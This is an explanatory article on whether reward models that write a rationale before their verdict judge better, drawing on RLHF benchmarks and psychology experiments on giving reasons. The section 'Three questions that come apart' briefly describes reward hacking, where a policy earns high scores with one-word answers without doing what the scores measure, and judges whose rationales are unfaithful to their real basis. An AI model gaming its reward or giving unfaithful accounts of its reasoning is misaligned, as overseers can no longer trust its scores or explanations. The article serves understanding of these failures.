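# Does making a reward model explain itself first improve or distort its judgments?

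## What does it mean for a reward model to explain itself first?

A reward model is an AI model that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers use the scores to train that other model, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. They also use them for evaluation, or to pick the best of several finished answers. Reward models exist because most of what people want from a chatbot is hard to write down as a rule. For example, no short program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, but a person who sees two letters can usually point to the better one, and a model can learn to predict that choice.

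The standard reward model outputs only a score. Many newer ones write out their reasons before giving the score, on the assumption that a model will compare two answers better if it has to do so in writing.

### Learning a score from human choices

Most later work follows the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI then trained a language model with 6 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its scores from that model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning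 from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model in this recipe is a scalar one: it outputs one number directly and writes no text. Its builders take a language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. Nobody supplies the right score, because the labelers only made choices. The link from choices to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in this form:

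P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

Here r(i) and r(j) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

"Better" is the answer the labeler chose and "worse" is the one the labeler rejected. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss small when the model gives the human choice a high probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the other, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes change the model's parameters the most. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to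 every score doesn't change the loss, and a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to another score.

A scalar reward model has to express everything that makes an answer good as one number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this makes these models likely to rely on surface features. For example, if most of the chosen answers in the data are detailed and polite, the model may learn to reward detail and politeness even on prompts where neither matters.

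### The same judgment with reasons first

In an invented example, a prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Answer A greets the user, sets out its steps in a tidy list and concludes with 12:05. Answer B is just "12:15". A scalar reward model might give A a score of 1.9 and B a score of 1.1, rewarding A's politeness and presentation even though B is correct.

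An explain-first judge reads the prompt and both answers, then writes a rationale before giving its verdict. It might write that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, that another 35 minutes makes 12:15, that answer A is friendlier but has the wrong time, and that the right time matters more. It then gives its verdict, answer B.

The order matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, a paper on a reward model that reconsiders only its uncertain verdicts, describe the usual generative judge with a formula that shortens to this:

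P(J, v | x) = P(J | x) × P(v | x, J)

Here x is the prompt and the two answers, J is the rationale and v is the verdict. A direct judge skips J and takes its verdict from P(v | x). So the rationale can change the verdict, including for the worse. If the judge had made an addition error and arrived at 12:05, it would very likely have chosen A.

The train example is pairwise. The judge chooses the better of two answers. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. (Scalar reward models usually learn from pairs but score pointwise.) The two formats often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on the same answers in both formats. The most consistent model, GPT-5-Chat, gave compatible results on 78% of pairs that differed clearly in quality and on 42% of pairs that were close. One reason is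 that a forced choice can look decisive even when the two scores barely differ, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the pairwise–pointwise gap. A finding about explaining first in one format therefore may not hold in the other.

Several kinds of judge can explain themselves. The simplest is a general language model with instructions, known as an LLM judge. Lambert's textbook reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, which tells the model to compare two answers without regard to their order or length, give a short explanation, and only then print a verdict of A, B or tie. Deleting one line of such a prompt removes the explanation, which makes these judges convenient to experiment on. A second kind is a language model trained specifically to judge, such as *RM-R1* (2025). Zhu and colleagues found that one version of it writes about 900 tokens per judgment on a common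 benchmark. A third kind has a built-in thinking mode and writes a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, lets the user set the thinking to low, medium or high. Such a model may reason at length even when asked for "only the verdict", so that instruction does not make it a direct judge.

Some generative reward models don't explain themselves first, though papers often treat "generative" and "explain-first" as synonyms. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, separate generative models that write a critique from those that supply only the probability of a word such as "yes", and so can judge without giving reasons. Other models are hybrids. Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes "semi-scalar" models that produce both a critique and a number. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar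 Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes the reasoning and a second, scalar model reads it and scores the answers. Comparing a scalar reward model with a generative one therefore tests many things at once, including architecture and training data. The clean test of explaining first is to run the same model on the same pairs, with and without the rationale.

### Three questions that come apart

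A claim that explaining first "improves" a reward model can mean that its verdicts are right more often. It can also mean that its scores stay reliable when a policy trains on them, rather than leading to reward hacking, where the policy earns high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. Or it can mean that the rationale is faithful, which means it gives the considerations that actually led to the verdict.

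Suppose the judge in the train example has a hidden bias towards short answers. It picks B, and its rationale cites a correct calculation that had no influence on the choice. The verdict is accurate, but the rationale is unfaithful. A policy trained on this judge will soon learn to give one-word answers because they score well, so the scores also fail under training. Suppose another judge picks A, the wrong answer, because it is longer and more polite, and gives that as its reason. Its rationale is faithful even though its verdict is wrong.

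In practice, a more accurate reward model also doesn't always train a better policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 finished answers, and the models' benchmark accuracy correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the picks. They then trained policies on 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, while some top scorers hardly helped because they descended from a different base model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues conclude that good RLHF requires an accurate reward model, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models of the time, higher scores on the leading benchmark went with worse results after training. Neither study tested rationales, but their results suggest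 that even if a rationale adds five points of accuracy, the policy may not benefit.

### The yardsticks, and the trouble with human labels

The oldest measure of a judge is agreement with human labels, the share of pairs on which the judge and the labeler choose the same answer. Labelers disagree with one another, which limits how high this score can go. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with each other on about 60% of comparisons among four texts, where chance would give 25%. A judge that matches 70% of such labels may be close to the highest possible score.

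The majority can also be wrong. A hurried labeler might well pick the friendly answer with the wrong arrival time, and a judge whose rationale catches the error would then lose a point. The 2019 paper warns more broadly that fitting the labelers does not show that their evaluations "capture what we really care about".

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this problem by building pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs or a false statement in one of two answers. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model gets a point whenever it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing earns 50%. RewardBench 2 sets one right answer against three wrong ones for most of its prompts, which lowers chance to 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.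 Both benchmarks are fixed sets of fairly clean text, and *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy on such sets can hide weaknesses that appear when prompts contain typos or irrelevant details, or when answers are formatted differently.

Order consistency can be measured without labels. The experimenter shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counts how often its preference changes. When Feng and colleagues did this with 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its preference on 76% of them and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25%. In their main test of thirteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent. It changed its preference on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from one capable model, as they do in reward model training. According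 to *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a common remedy is to run both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

Some of this instability is random and unrelated to order, which is why *The Coin Flip Judge?* also defines consistency over repeated runs under fixed conditions. A consistent judge can still be a bad one. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer passes the swap test perfectly. People do not pass it perfectly either. In the study by Feng and colleagues, twenty graduate students gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, but different students judged the two orders, so those figures mix order effects with ordinary disagreement.

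### Counting repairs and breakages

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a rationale changes a judge's individual verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs when it answers directly. When it reasons first, some of its verdicts change. Changes from wrong to right are called repairs, and changes from right to wrong are called breakages.

| | Right without reasons | Repairs (of 20 errors) | Breakages (of 80 right verdicts) | Right with reasons |
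|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that helps | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87 |
| Reasoning that harms | 80 | 4 | 9 | 75 |

The harmful reasoning corrected 20% of the wrong verdicts and spoiled only 11% of the correct ones, but it still lowered accuracy because there were four times as many correct verdicts. For reasoning to improve a judge that is 80% accurate, the repair rate has to be more than four times the breakage rate, and at 95% accuracy it has to be more than nineteen times. The helpful reasoning in the table repairs 60% of errors and breaks about 6% of correct verdicts. At those same rates, a judge that starts with 95 correct verdicts out of 100 would repair 3, break 6 and end at 92. The examples of corrected errors that papers often include are therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps, unless the paper also reports how many correct verdicts it spoiled.

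The model built by Zhu and colleagues states a verdict, reflects in writing and then states a final verdict, so it doesn't quite explain itself first. Unusually, they report how many more verdicts this reflection corrected than it made wrong. The difference was 77 on RewardBench and 1,233 on RM-Bench, a harder test built around subtle differences in content. In one variant, which they trained without their method for encouraging revision, reflection lowered accuracy on RewardBench, where few first verdicts were wrong, from 91.2% to 90.0%, but raised it on the harder JudgeBench from 62.9% to 74.2%.

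## When does giving reasons make people's judgments worse?

Giving reasons can also make people's judgments worse, and psychologists have studied how since the 1980s. In their usual procedure, called reasons analysis, one group lists reasons for a preference before stating it, while a control group first writes about something unrelated. This is close to the clean test of a reward model, which compares its judgments with and without a rationale. But people can't undo having explained a preference, so experimenters have to compare two groups. They can measure whether explaining lowers the average quality of judgments, but not how many individual judgments it corrected or spoiled.

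### Jams and college courses

In the best-known of these experiments, from *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The jams varied widely in quality. Experts had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to a teaching video about the experiment by the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half wrote about why they had chosen their college major. Then everyone rated the jams.

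The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks re-examine the experiment in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. They report that the students' ratings had an average correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 in the group that had given reasons. A correlation of 1 means that a student's ratings follow the experts' perfectly, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

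That is a large drop. With five jams, the rank correlation is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences between the student's ranks and the experts'. Suppose a student agrees with the experts except that she swaps the best and fourth-best jams. Each of those two jams is three places off, so D is 9 + 9 = 18 and the correlation is 0.10, about the average for students who gave reasons. If she instead swaps the best and third-best jams, and also the fourth and fifth, D is 10 and the correlation is 0.50, a little below the control average.

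Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. If students ranked five jams at random, their individual correlations would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over about 24 students shrinks that deviation to about 0.1, so two such averages would typically differ by about 0.14. The actual difference was 0.44, roughly three times as much. The small number of jams is a more serious limitation. If one of the good jams had a fault that is easy to put into words, students would mark it down after explaining, and testing more students on the same five jams would not reveal the problem.

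Newell and Shanks have a different worry. Most of the students wrote their reasons from memory, after tasting all five jams. They may have confused the tastes and relied on whatever was easiest to recall. A footnote in the original paper gives this some support. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Newell and Shanks accept that five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

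No one seems to have directly replicated the jam study in the more than thirty years since it appeared. It is not among the 145 studies on the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* page of FORRT's online register of replication attempts, though the register may be incomplete. The teaching video only demonstrates the procedure. The most famous number in this literature therefore comes from one experiment with 49 people.

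In a second, larger experiment, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students about college courses and tested two kinds of introspection. One group analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, another rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both kinds of introspection led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. This expert opinion came from student evaluations of the courses.

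### Reasons that are easy to say

Wilson and Schooler explain the two effects differently. In their account of reasons analysis, people often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked for reasons, they mention features that come to mind easily and sound plausible, such as how tart or chunky a jam is. Those features may have had little to do with their first reaction. But after writing them down, people give them more weight and give less weight to features that mattered but are hard to name.

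Giving reasons could reverse a preference. Suppose a taster unconsciously gives texture a weight of 0.6 and sweetness a weight of 0.4. Jam A scores 8 for texture and 4 for sweetness, and Jam B scores 5 and 8. If sweetness is easier to write about, giving reasons might shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, which would change the taster's preference from Jam A to Jam B.

| | Jam A | Jam B | Preferred |
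|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 | A |
| With reasons (0.3 and 0.7) | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1 | B |

Only the weights have changed. Each jam has the same scores in both rows, and sweetness is a point in B's favour, so the taster has perceived nothing new and made no factual mistake.

A much smaller shift would have been enough. If w is the weight on texture and 1 − w the weight on sweetness, A leads B by 3w − 4(1 − w), which is 7w − 4. The lead disappears when w falls to 4/7, or about 0.571, so lowering the weight on texture from 0.60 to 0.57 makes B the winner. If A had been better on both features, no change of weights could have made B win. On this account, giving reasons is most dangerous when the options are close and each is better in some respect. It also does damage only if the original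 weights were good. Someone who at first gives far too much weight to the label on the jar might choose better after having to justify the choice.

The group that rated every attribute had a different problem. Wilson and Schooler propose that rating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so that they distinguish less between the options. Suppose a student is choosing between two courses and cares almost entirely about the teaching, which she would rate 9 in one and 4 in the other. She also has to rate the reading load, the timetable, the exam and the room. She gives the first course 5, 6, 5 and 5 on these, and the second 6, 5, 6 and 6. If she goes by the average of all five ratings, the first course gets 6.0 and the second 5.4. The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 0.6, so one careless rating could reverse it.

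Giving reasons does not seem to flatten judgments in this way. Wilson and Schooler found that students who gave reasons spread their ratings as widely as the control group did. They still had definite preferences, but these differed from the control group's. The distinction is useful for AI judges because some prompts ask for a free explanation while others ask for a rating on each item of a checklist, and the two instructions could lead to different errors.

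### Posters and later regret

One objection to both experiments is that experts can't tell a student which jam to like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, agreeing that a person who is happy with a brand that experts dislike has made no mistake. They therefore ran an experiment that judged people's choices by how satisfied they later were with them.

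Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh, which students had liked best in a pretest. The other three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All then rated the posters from 1 to 9. The experimenter then unexpectedly offered each woman a poster to keep and left the room while she chose.

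On average, the control group rated the paintings about 7 and the humorous posters 3.9, while the women who had given reasons rated them 6.0 and 5.5. The women who had given reasons were also less likely to take a painting home (14 of 22, or 64%) than those in the control group (20 of 21, or 95%).

About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter phoned them and reached 40 of the 43. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining their answers, with 0 as the overall average, the control group scored 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26. On the day of the choice, the women who gave reasons had rated their chosen posters at least as highly as the control group did.

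Wilson and colleagues conclude that giving reasons changes a preference only temporarily. A woman who has just written that the cat poster is funny takes that poster home. She doesn't repeat the analysis every time she looks at her wall, so her usual taste returns and she regrets the choice. This explanation fits the main result, but it fits less well with the satisfaction scores of women who chose paintings. If regret came only from switching to a humorous poster, women who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as satisfied as control women who took one. They averaged −0.10, while the control women averaged 0.23. The groups are small, and the women's own choices determined which group they were in, so the difference is little evidence either way. Wilson and colleagues say their explanation needs more direct testing.

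The experiment better supports the first half of the account, that people adopt whatever attitude their reasons happen to express. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster). For the paintings, the averages were closer (1.59 against 1.20), yet the control group strongly preferred the paintings. Apparently, it was easier to explain what was good about a humorous poster than about a Monet. An assistant coded how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with the women's later ratings.

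Newell and Shanks report a similarly close match in the jam study and use it to question the usual interpretation. They think it shows that the students knew the immediate basis of their ratings, even if that basis differed from the experts'. They add that the students may have expected someone to check their answers for consistency, so they made their ratings fit their reasons. The experimenter in the poster study took some precautions against this. She threw the sheet of reasons in the bin before the women rated anything, and they put their ratings through a slot in a covered box. These measures reduce the wish to look consistent to others, but a person may still want to be consistent in her own eyes.

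The women's reasons closely matched their ratings. If the reasons did determine the ratings, they were faithful rationales, yet the women ended up less happy with their choices. So a judge whose verdicts always follow from its stated reasons may still judge worse than it would without them.

The poster study partly answers the worry about memory. The women sat about three metres from the posters while they wrote, so they could look up and check, but their preferences still changed.

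Giving reasons seemed to affect people less when they knew more about the subject. Wilson and colleagues split the women by how many art courses they had taken. Those with less training rated the paintings 7.4 in the control group and 5.6 after giving reasons, while their ratings of the humorous posters rose from 3.6 to 6.1. Among those with more training, ratings of the paintings hardly changed (6.3 and 6.5), and ratings of the humorous posters rose only from 4.2 to 5.0. The difference between women with more and less training was only marginally significant, partly because the first eight participants had not answered the question about courses. But an earlier experiment on political attitudes, by Timothy Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn, found the same pattern. People who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after explaining them, while knowledgeable people did not. The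 suggested reason is that an expert's beliefs about a subject mostly support the same judgment, so it makes little difference which of them comes to mind first.

The effect of explaining also depends on what people are judging. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener. There are few plausible reasons for liking one, and they are probably the real ones, so explaining should do no harm. They also considered whether people just needed longer to think. In another experiment, people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

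All of these experiments concern preferences, where even a person's later satisfaction is an imperfect standard. Predictions are easier to check, and *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) discusses reasons analysis in predictions, such as which team will win a game, as well as in preferences. Wilson and Schooler claimed only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Halberstadt and Wilson don't recommend trusting intuition in general either. They write that people often make good decisions from quick, unanalysed responses, but that those responses can also contain prejudice and other unwanted influences that people fail to notice.

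### Describing a face

Putting something into words can also make people less accurate, even when they give no reasons. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup of eight photographs. This effect is called verbal overshadowing. According to *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* (Hatano, Ueno and colleagues, 2015), researchers have also found it with voices and with tastes, which are what people judged in the jam study.

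Unlike the jam study, this result has been tested in a large replication. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) combined experiments from 31 laboratories, which all used the original video and lineup and registered their plans in advance. Participants watched the 44-second video and spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. They also did a crossword for 20 minutes. The organisers had meant the crossword to come before the description, as in the main 1990 experiment, but the instructions put it afterwards by mistake. After one laboratory noticed, 22 laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order. Comparing the two versions showed that the size of the effect depended heavily on timing.

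| Change in correct identifications after describing the robber | Description right after the video, lineup later | Description 20 minutes after the video, lineup at once |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiments (1990) | −22 points | −25 points |
| Replication | −4.0 points | −16.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval of the replication | −7.2 to −0.9 | −20.5 to −12.1 |
| Laboratories in the replication | 31 | 22 |

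In the intended order, all 22 laboratories found that describing the robber lowered accuracy. In the accidental order, the effect was too small for any single laboratory to distinguish from zero. The original experiment with that order used a delay of 10 minutes rather than 20. Swapping the tasks changes both the time between seeing the robber and describing him and the time between describing him and seeing the lineup, so Alogna and colleagues can't say which delay matters. In *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and note that describing a face immediately can even help people recognise it later.

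It's less clear that the witnesses' memory got worse. They could also say that the robber was not in the lineup, so a witness who became more cautious would identify him less often even if their memory was intact. Among participants in the replication who made an error, those who had described the robber were more likely than controls to have picked nobody rather than a wrong face, which suggests caution. But the robber was present in every lineup, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was caution or worse memory.

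Separating them requires some lineups without the culprit. In an invented case, 60 of 100 witnesses pick the robber when he is there, and 30 of 100 pick an innocent man when he isn't. After describing the robber, only 45 pick him. What this means depends on the second number. A standard measure of the ability to tell the guilty from the innocent is

d′ = z(share of correct picks) − z(share of wrong picks)

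where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. At first, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.78. If wrong picks stay at 30 after the description, d′ falls to 0.40, and the witnesses have become worse at telling the faces apart. If wrong picks fall to 18, d′ is 0.79. The witnesses are then just as good at it as before, and have only become more reluctant to choose.

The two experiments that used such lineups disagree about whether describing the culprit makes people worse at telling guilty from innocent. Brent Wilson (not the Wilson who ran the jam study) and colleagues found that it did, but only when people wrote the description 20 minutes after the video. These late descriptions contained more features that everyone in the lineup shared and fewer that picked out the culprit. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, then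 used the same procedure with 1,000 adults aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. In both age groups, people who had described the culprit identified him less often, but they were no worse at telling guilty from innocent, and the pattern fitted greater caution. The drop in correct identifications is well established, but it is still unclear what causes it.

Two explanations assume that memory, or access to it, does suffer. In the first, the words partly replace the picture, so a witness who has written "long nose" later remembers a generic long nose. In the second, the picture survives, but writing puts the witness into a verbal way of thinking that suits faces badly, and she doesn't switch back in time. Hatano and colleagues describe evidence for both. Overshadowing is clearer when experimenters press people for as many details as possible than when they tell people to write only what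 they are sure of. This favours the first explanation, since pressure produces more inaccurate details. Describing an unrelated face, such as a parent's, also harms recognition of the robber. This seems to favour the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because a small neural network that Hatano and colleagues built on the first explanation's principles also got worse at recognising a face after it had put a different face into words.

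In these experiments people write after the face has disappeared, and then rely on what they remember. Reasons analysis can do harm even without this reliance on memory, since the women in the poster study could see what they were judging. In both lines of research, the harm comes when the features that people can easily name are poor guides to the answer, such as the colours of a painting or a nose that half the lineup has.

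### Rules and their exceptions

Explaining can also mislead people while they are still learning what to look for. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) ran two experiments in which participants learned to categorize man-made objects in one and people in the other. They asked some participants to explain why each example belonged to its category. This prompted those participants to look for a broad rule, and when the rule had exceptions, they learned the categories less well than participants who were not asked to explain.

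Suppose someone has to learn which of ten mushrooms are poisonous, and eight of them fit the rule that red ones are poisonous and brown ones are safe. A learner who has to explain will tend to settle on colour and get the two exceptions wrong, because "it is red" is a satisfying explanation and "it is this particular mushroom" is hardly an explanation. A learner who memorises the mushrooms can get all ten right.

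This differs from the weighting account because colour is the best single guide, and the learner is right to rely on it most of the time but wrong to apply it to every case. An average over many judgments may hide this error, especially if exceptions are rare. Looking for a rule helps when there is one that holds for every example.

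## When do reasons help people, or change nothing?

Giving reasons made people worse at rating jams and choosing posters, but better at some other tasks. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found both effects in one laboratory study.

### Advertisements and the Amazon

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, describes two tasks, judging how much people would like certain advertisements and estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon River. One group of participants simply answered, and the other had to give reasons. Giving reasons made participants less accurate about the advertisements and more accurate about the facts.

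Hogarth argues that people find it hard to say which features make an advertisement likeable, or how to add them up, so their own liking is probably the better guide. A first guess about the Amazon's length is easier to improve. Someone who has just read about a 900-kilometre drive might guess 1,500 kilometres. If she has to give reasons, she may recall that South America is about 5,000 kilometres across at its widest and that the river winds across most of it. She might then settle on 6,000, close to the usual figure of about 6,400.

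Hogarth draws on the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's general idea that people judge best when their way of thinking fits the task. Some tasks suit intuition and others step-by-step analysis. Hammond and his colleagues found support for this in a 1987 study of highway engineers judging road safety. Hogarth also cites forecasting research in which people split a quantity into parts, estimated each part and combined the results by a rule. Their answers were more accurate than direct estimates.

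This task-fit hypothesis is only useful if one can tell in advance which kind of task it is, and that can be difficult. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009) describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who thought about their reasons predicted the winners of basketball games less well than people who relied on intuition. One might have expected reasons to help, since the winner of a game is a matter of fact, like the length of a river.

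*Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) proposes a more specific rule, that giving reasons should help if the things that matter are easy to put into words and do harm if they aren't. This extends the explanation of the jam study to cases where reasons help.

They tested it on analogies, which seem to call for analysis. In their first experiment, 72 students read pairs of short stories and rated how well each pair matched. In one original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realises that the hunter wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and the hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. One comparison story has the same plot with different characters. A country survives a badly aimed missile attack by its neighbour, offers to sell the neighbour computers, and gets a promise of peace. Another has similar characters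 but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to shoot, and he shoots her anyway.

The country at war is the better analogy. Students who had to give reasons were worse at telling such deep similarities from superficial ones, and they rated the stories as better matches overall. This is probably because "both stories have a bird" is much easier to write than a description of how one event led to another. In earlier research by Gick and Holyoak, 60% of people who described how two analogous stories were alike left out the analogy. So giving reasons can make people worse even at a task that rewards careful reasoning, if they can't easily say what they have noticed.

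### Reasons that changed nothing

Giving reasons often has no measurable effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people estimate how poisonous invented bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50. The clues were the length of a bug's legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. In one experiment, with 110 people, the answer was a weighted sum:

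toxicity = 4a + 3b + 2c + d

Each letter stands for one feature, scored from 0 to 5. A bug with scores of 2, 3, 1 and 4 has a toxicity of 8 + 9 + 2 + 4 = 23. People can do well here by working out how much each feature counts. In the other experiment, with 144 people, the formula also multiplied features together. That makes a rule hard to find, and people usually do better by remembering similar bugs.

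Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to justify their estimates neither helped people with the simple sum nor harmed them with the harder formula. They had expected both effects because they thought justification would push people towards rules, but it did not make people more likely to use them. On new bugs at the end, the typical error with the simple sum was 6.2 points for people who had justified their estimates and 5.8 for the control group. With the harder formula, the errors were 6.2 and 5.5. Justification slightly lowered people's confidence in the estimates they had just explained.

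These results are stronger evidence against a benefit than against a small harm. With the simple sum, the final test results were about 11 times more likely if justification didn't help than if it did. But the group that justified its estimates did slightly worse in both experiments, and a small real difference is still possible.

The procedure also differs from explaining first, because people justified only 20 of their 250 practice estimates, each after they had made it. They knew they might have to explain any estimate, so the experiments tested whether expecting to explain changes a judgment. Most of the explanations were superficial, and people who wrote better ones were no more accurate.

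Thorsteinson and Withrow did ask for reasons before ratings. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, one fact at a time. One group then spent four minutes listing reasons for liking or disliking each apartment. The other groups spent that time thinking silently or doing an unrelated task, or skipped it and rated the apartments immediately. On a scale from 1 to 9, students gave the best apartment 7.0 on average and the worst 4.5. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

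The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Each group had about 38 students, and the gap between a student's ratings of the best and worst apartments varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. The average gaps in two groups would have had to differ by about 1.1 points for the difference to be significant. Giving reasons could therefore have removed a third of the 2.5-point gap without the experiment detecting it.

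Still, a plausible reason for the result is that the students had only read about the apartments, as Thorsteinson and Withrow point out. Someone who visits an apartment gets impressions that are hard to describe, and listing reasons may crowd these out. A student who has only read a list of facts has few such impressions.

In the second experiment, students chose between four cars after reading 48 facts. Of those who could take notes, 71% chose the car with the most good features, compared with 49% of those who had to think it over from memory. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). The result suggests that writing can help by keeping facts available, even if writing reasons has no effect.

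### The claim that it is better not to think

For a time, many psychologists took seriously a bolder claim, that people make complex choices better when they don't think about them. In 2004 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis published experiments in which people read many facts about apartments or possible roommates. Some then thought about the options for a few minutes, while others did a distracting task. The distracted people distinguished more sharply between good and bad options. Dijksterhuis argued that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at once and gives too much weight to the obvious ones, whereas unconscious thought can handle more facts and weighs them better.

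A 2006 study of car choices in *Science* made the idea famous. Newell and Shanks recount in the MIT Press Reader that 60% of the distracted people chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. Random guessing would also give 25%. But each group had only 20 people, so the percentages amount to about 12 people against 5.

Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008) combined 17 experiments and found little evidence that unconscious thought has an advantage. Supporters replied in a 2011 meta-analysis that the effect was real but depended on conditions such as a short period of thought and a word-search puzzle as the distraction.

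Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then ran a large experiment that met those conditions. Each of 399 students chose once between four cars and once between four apartments, making one choice after thinking about it and the other after three minutes on a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily explain. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%.

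Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from published studies. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured thinking, and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations. But the studies that found a clear advantage tended to be small, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. A statistical correction for this reduced the advantage to 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

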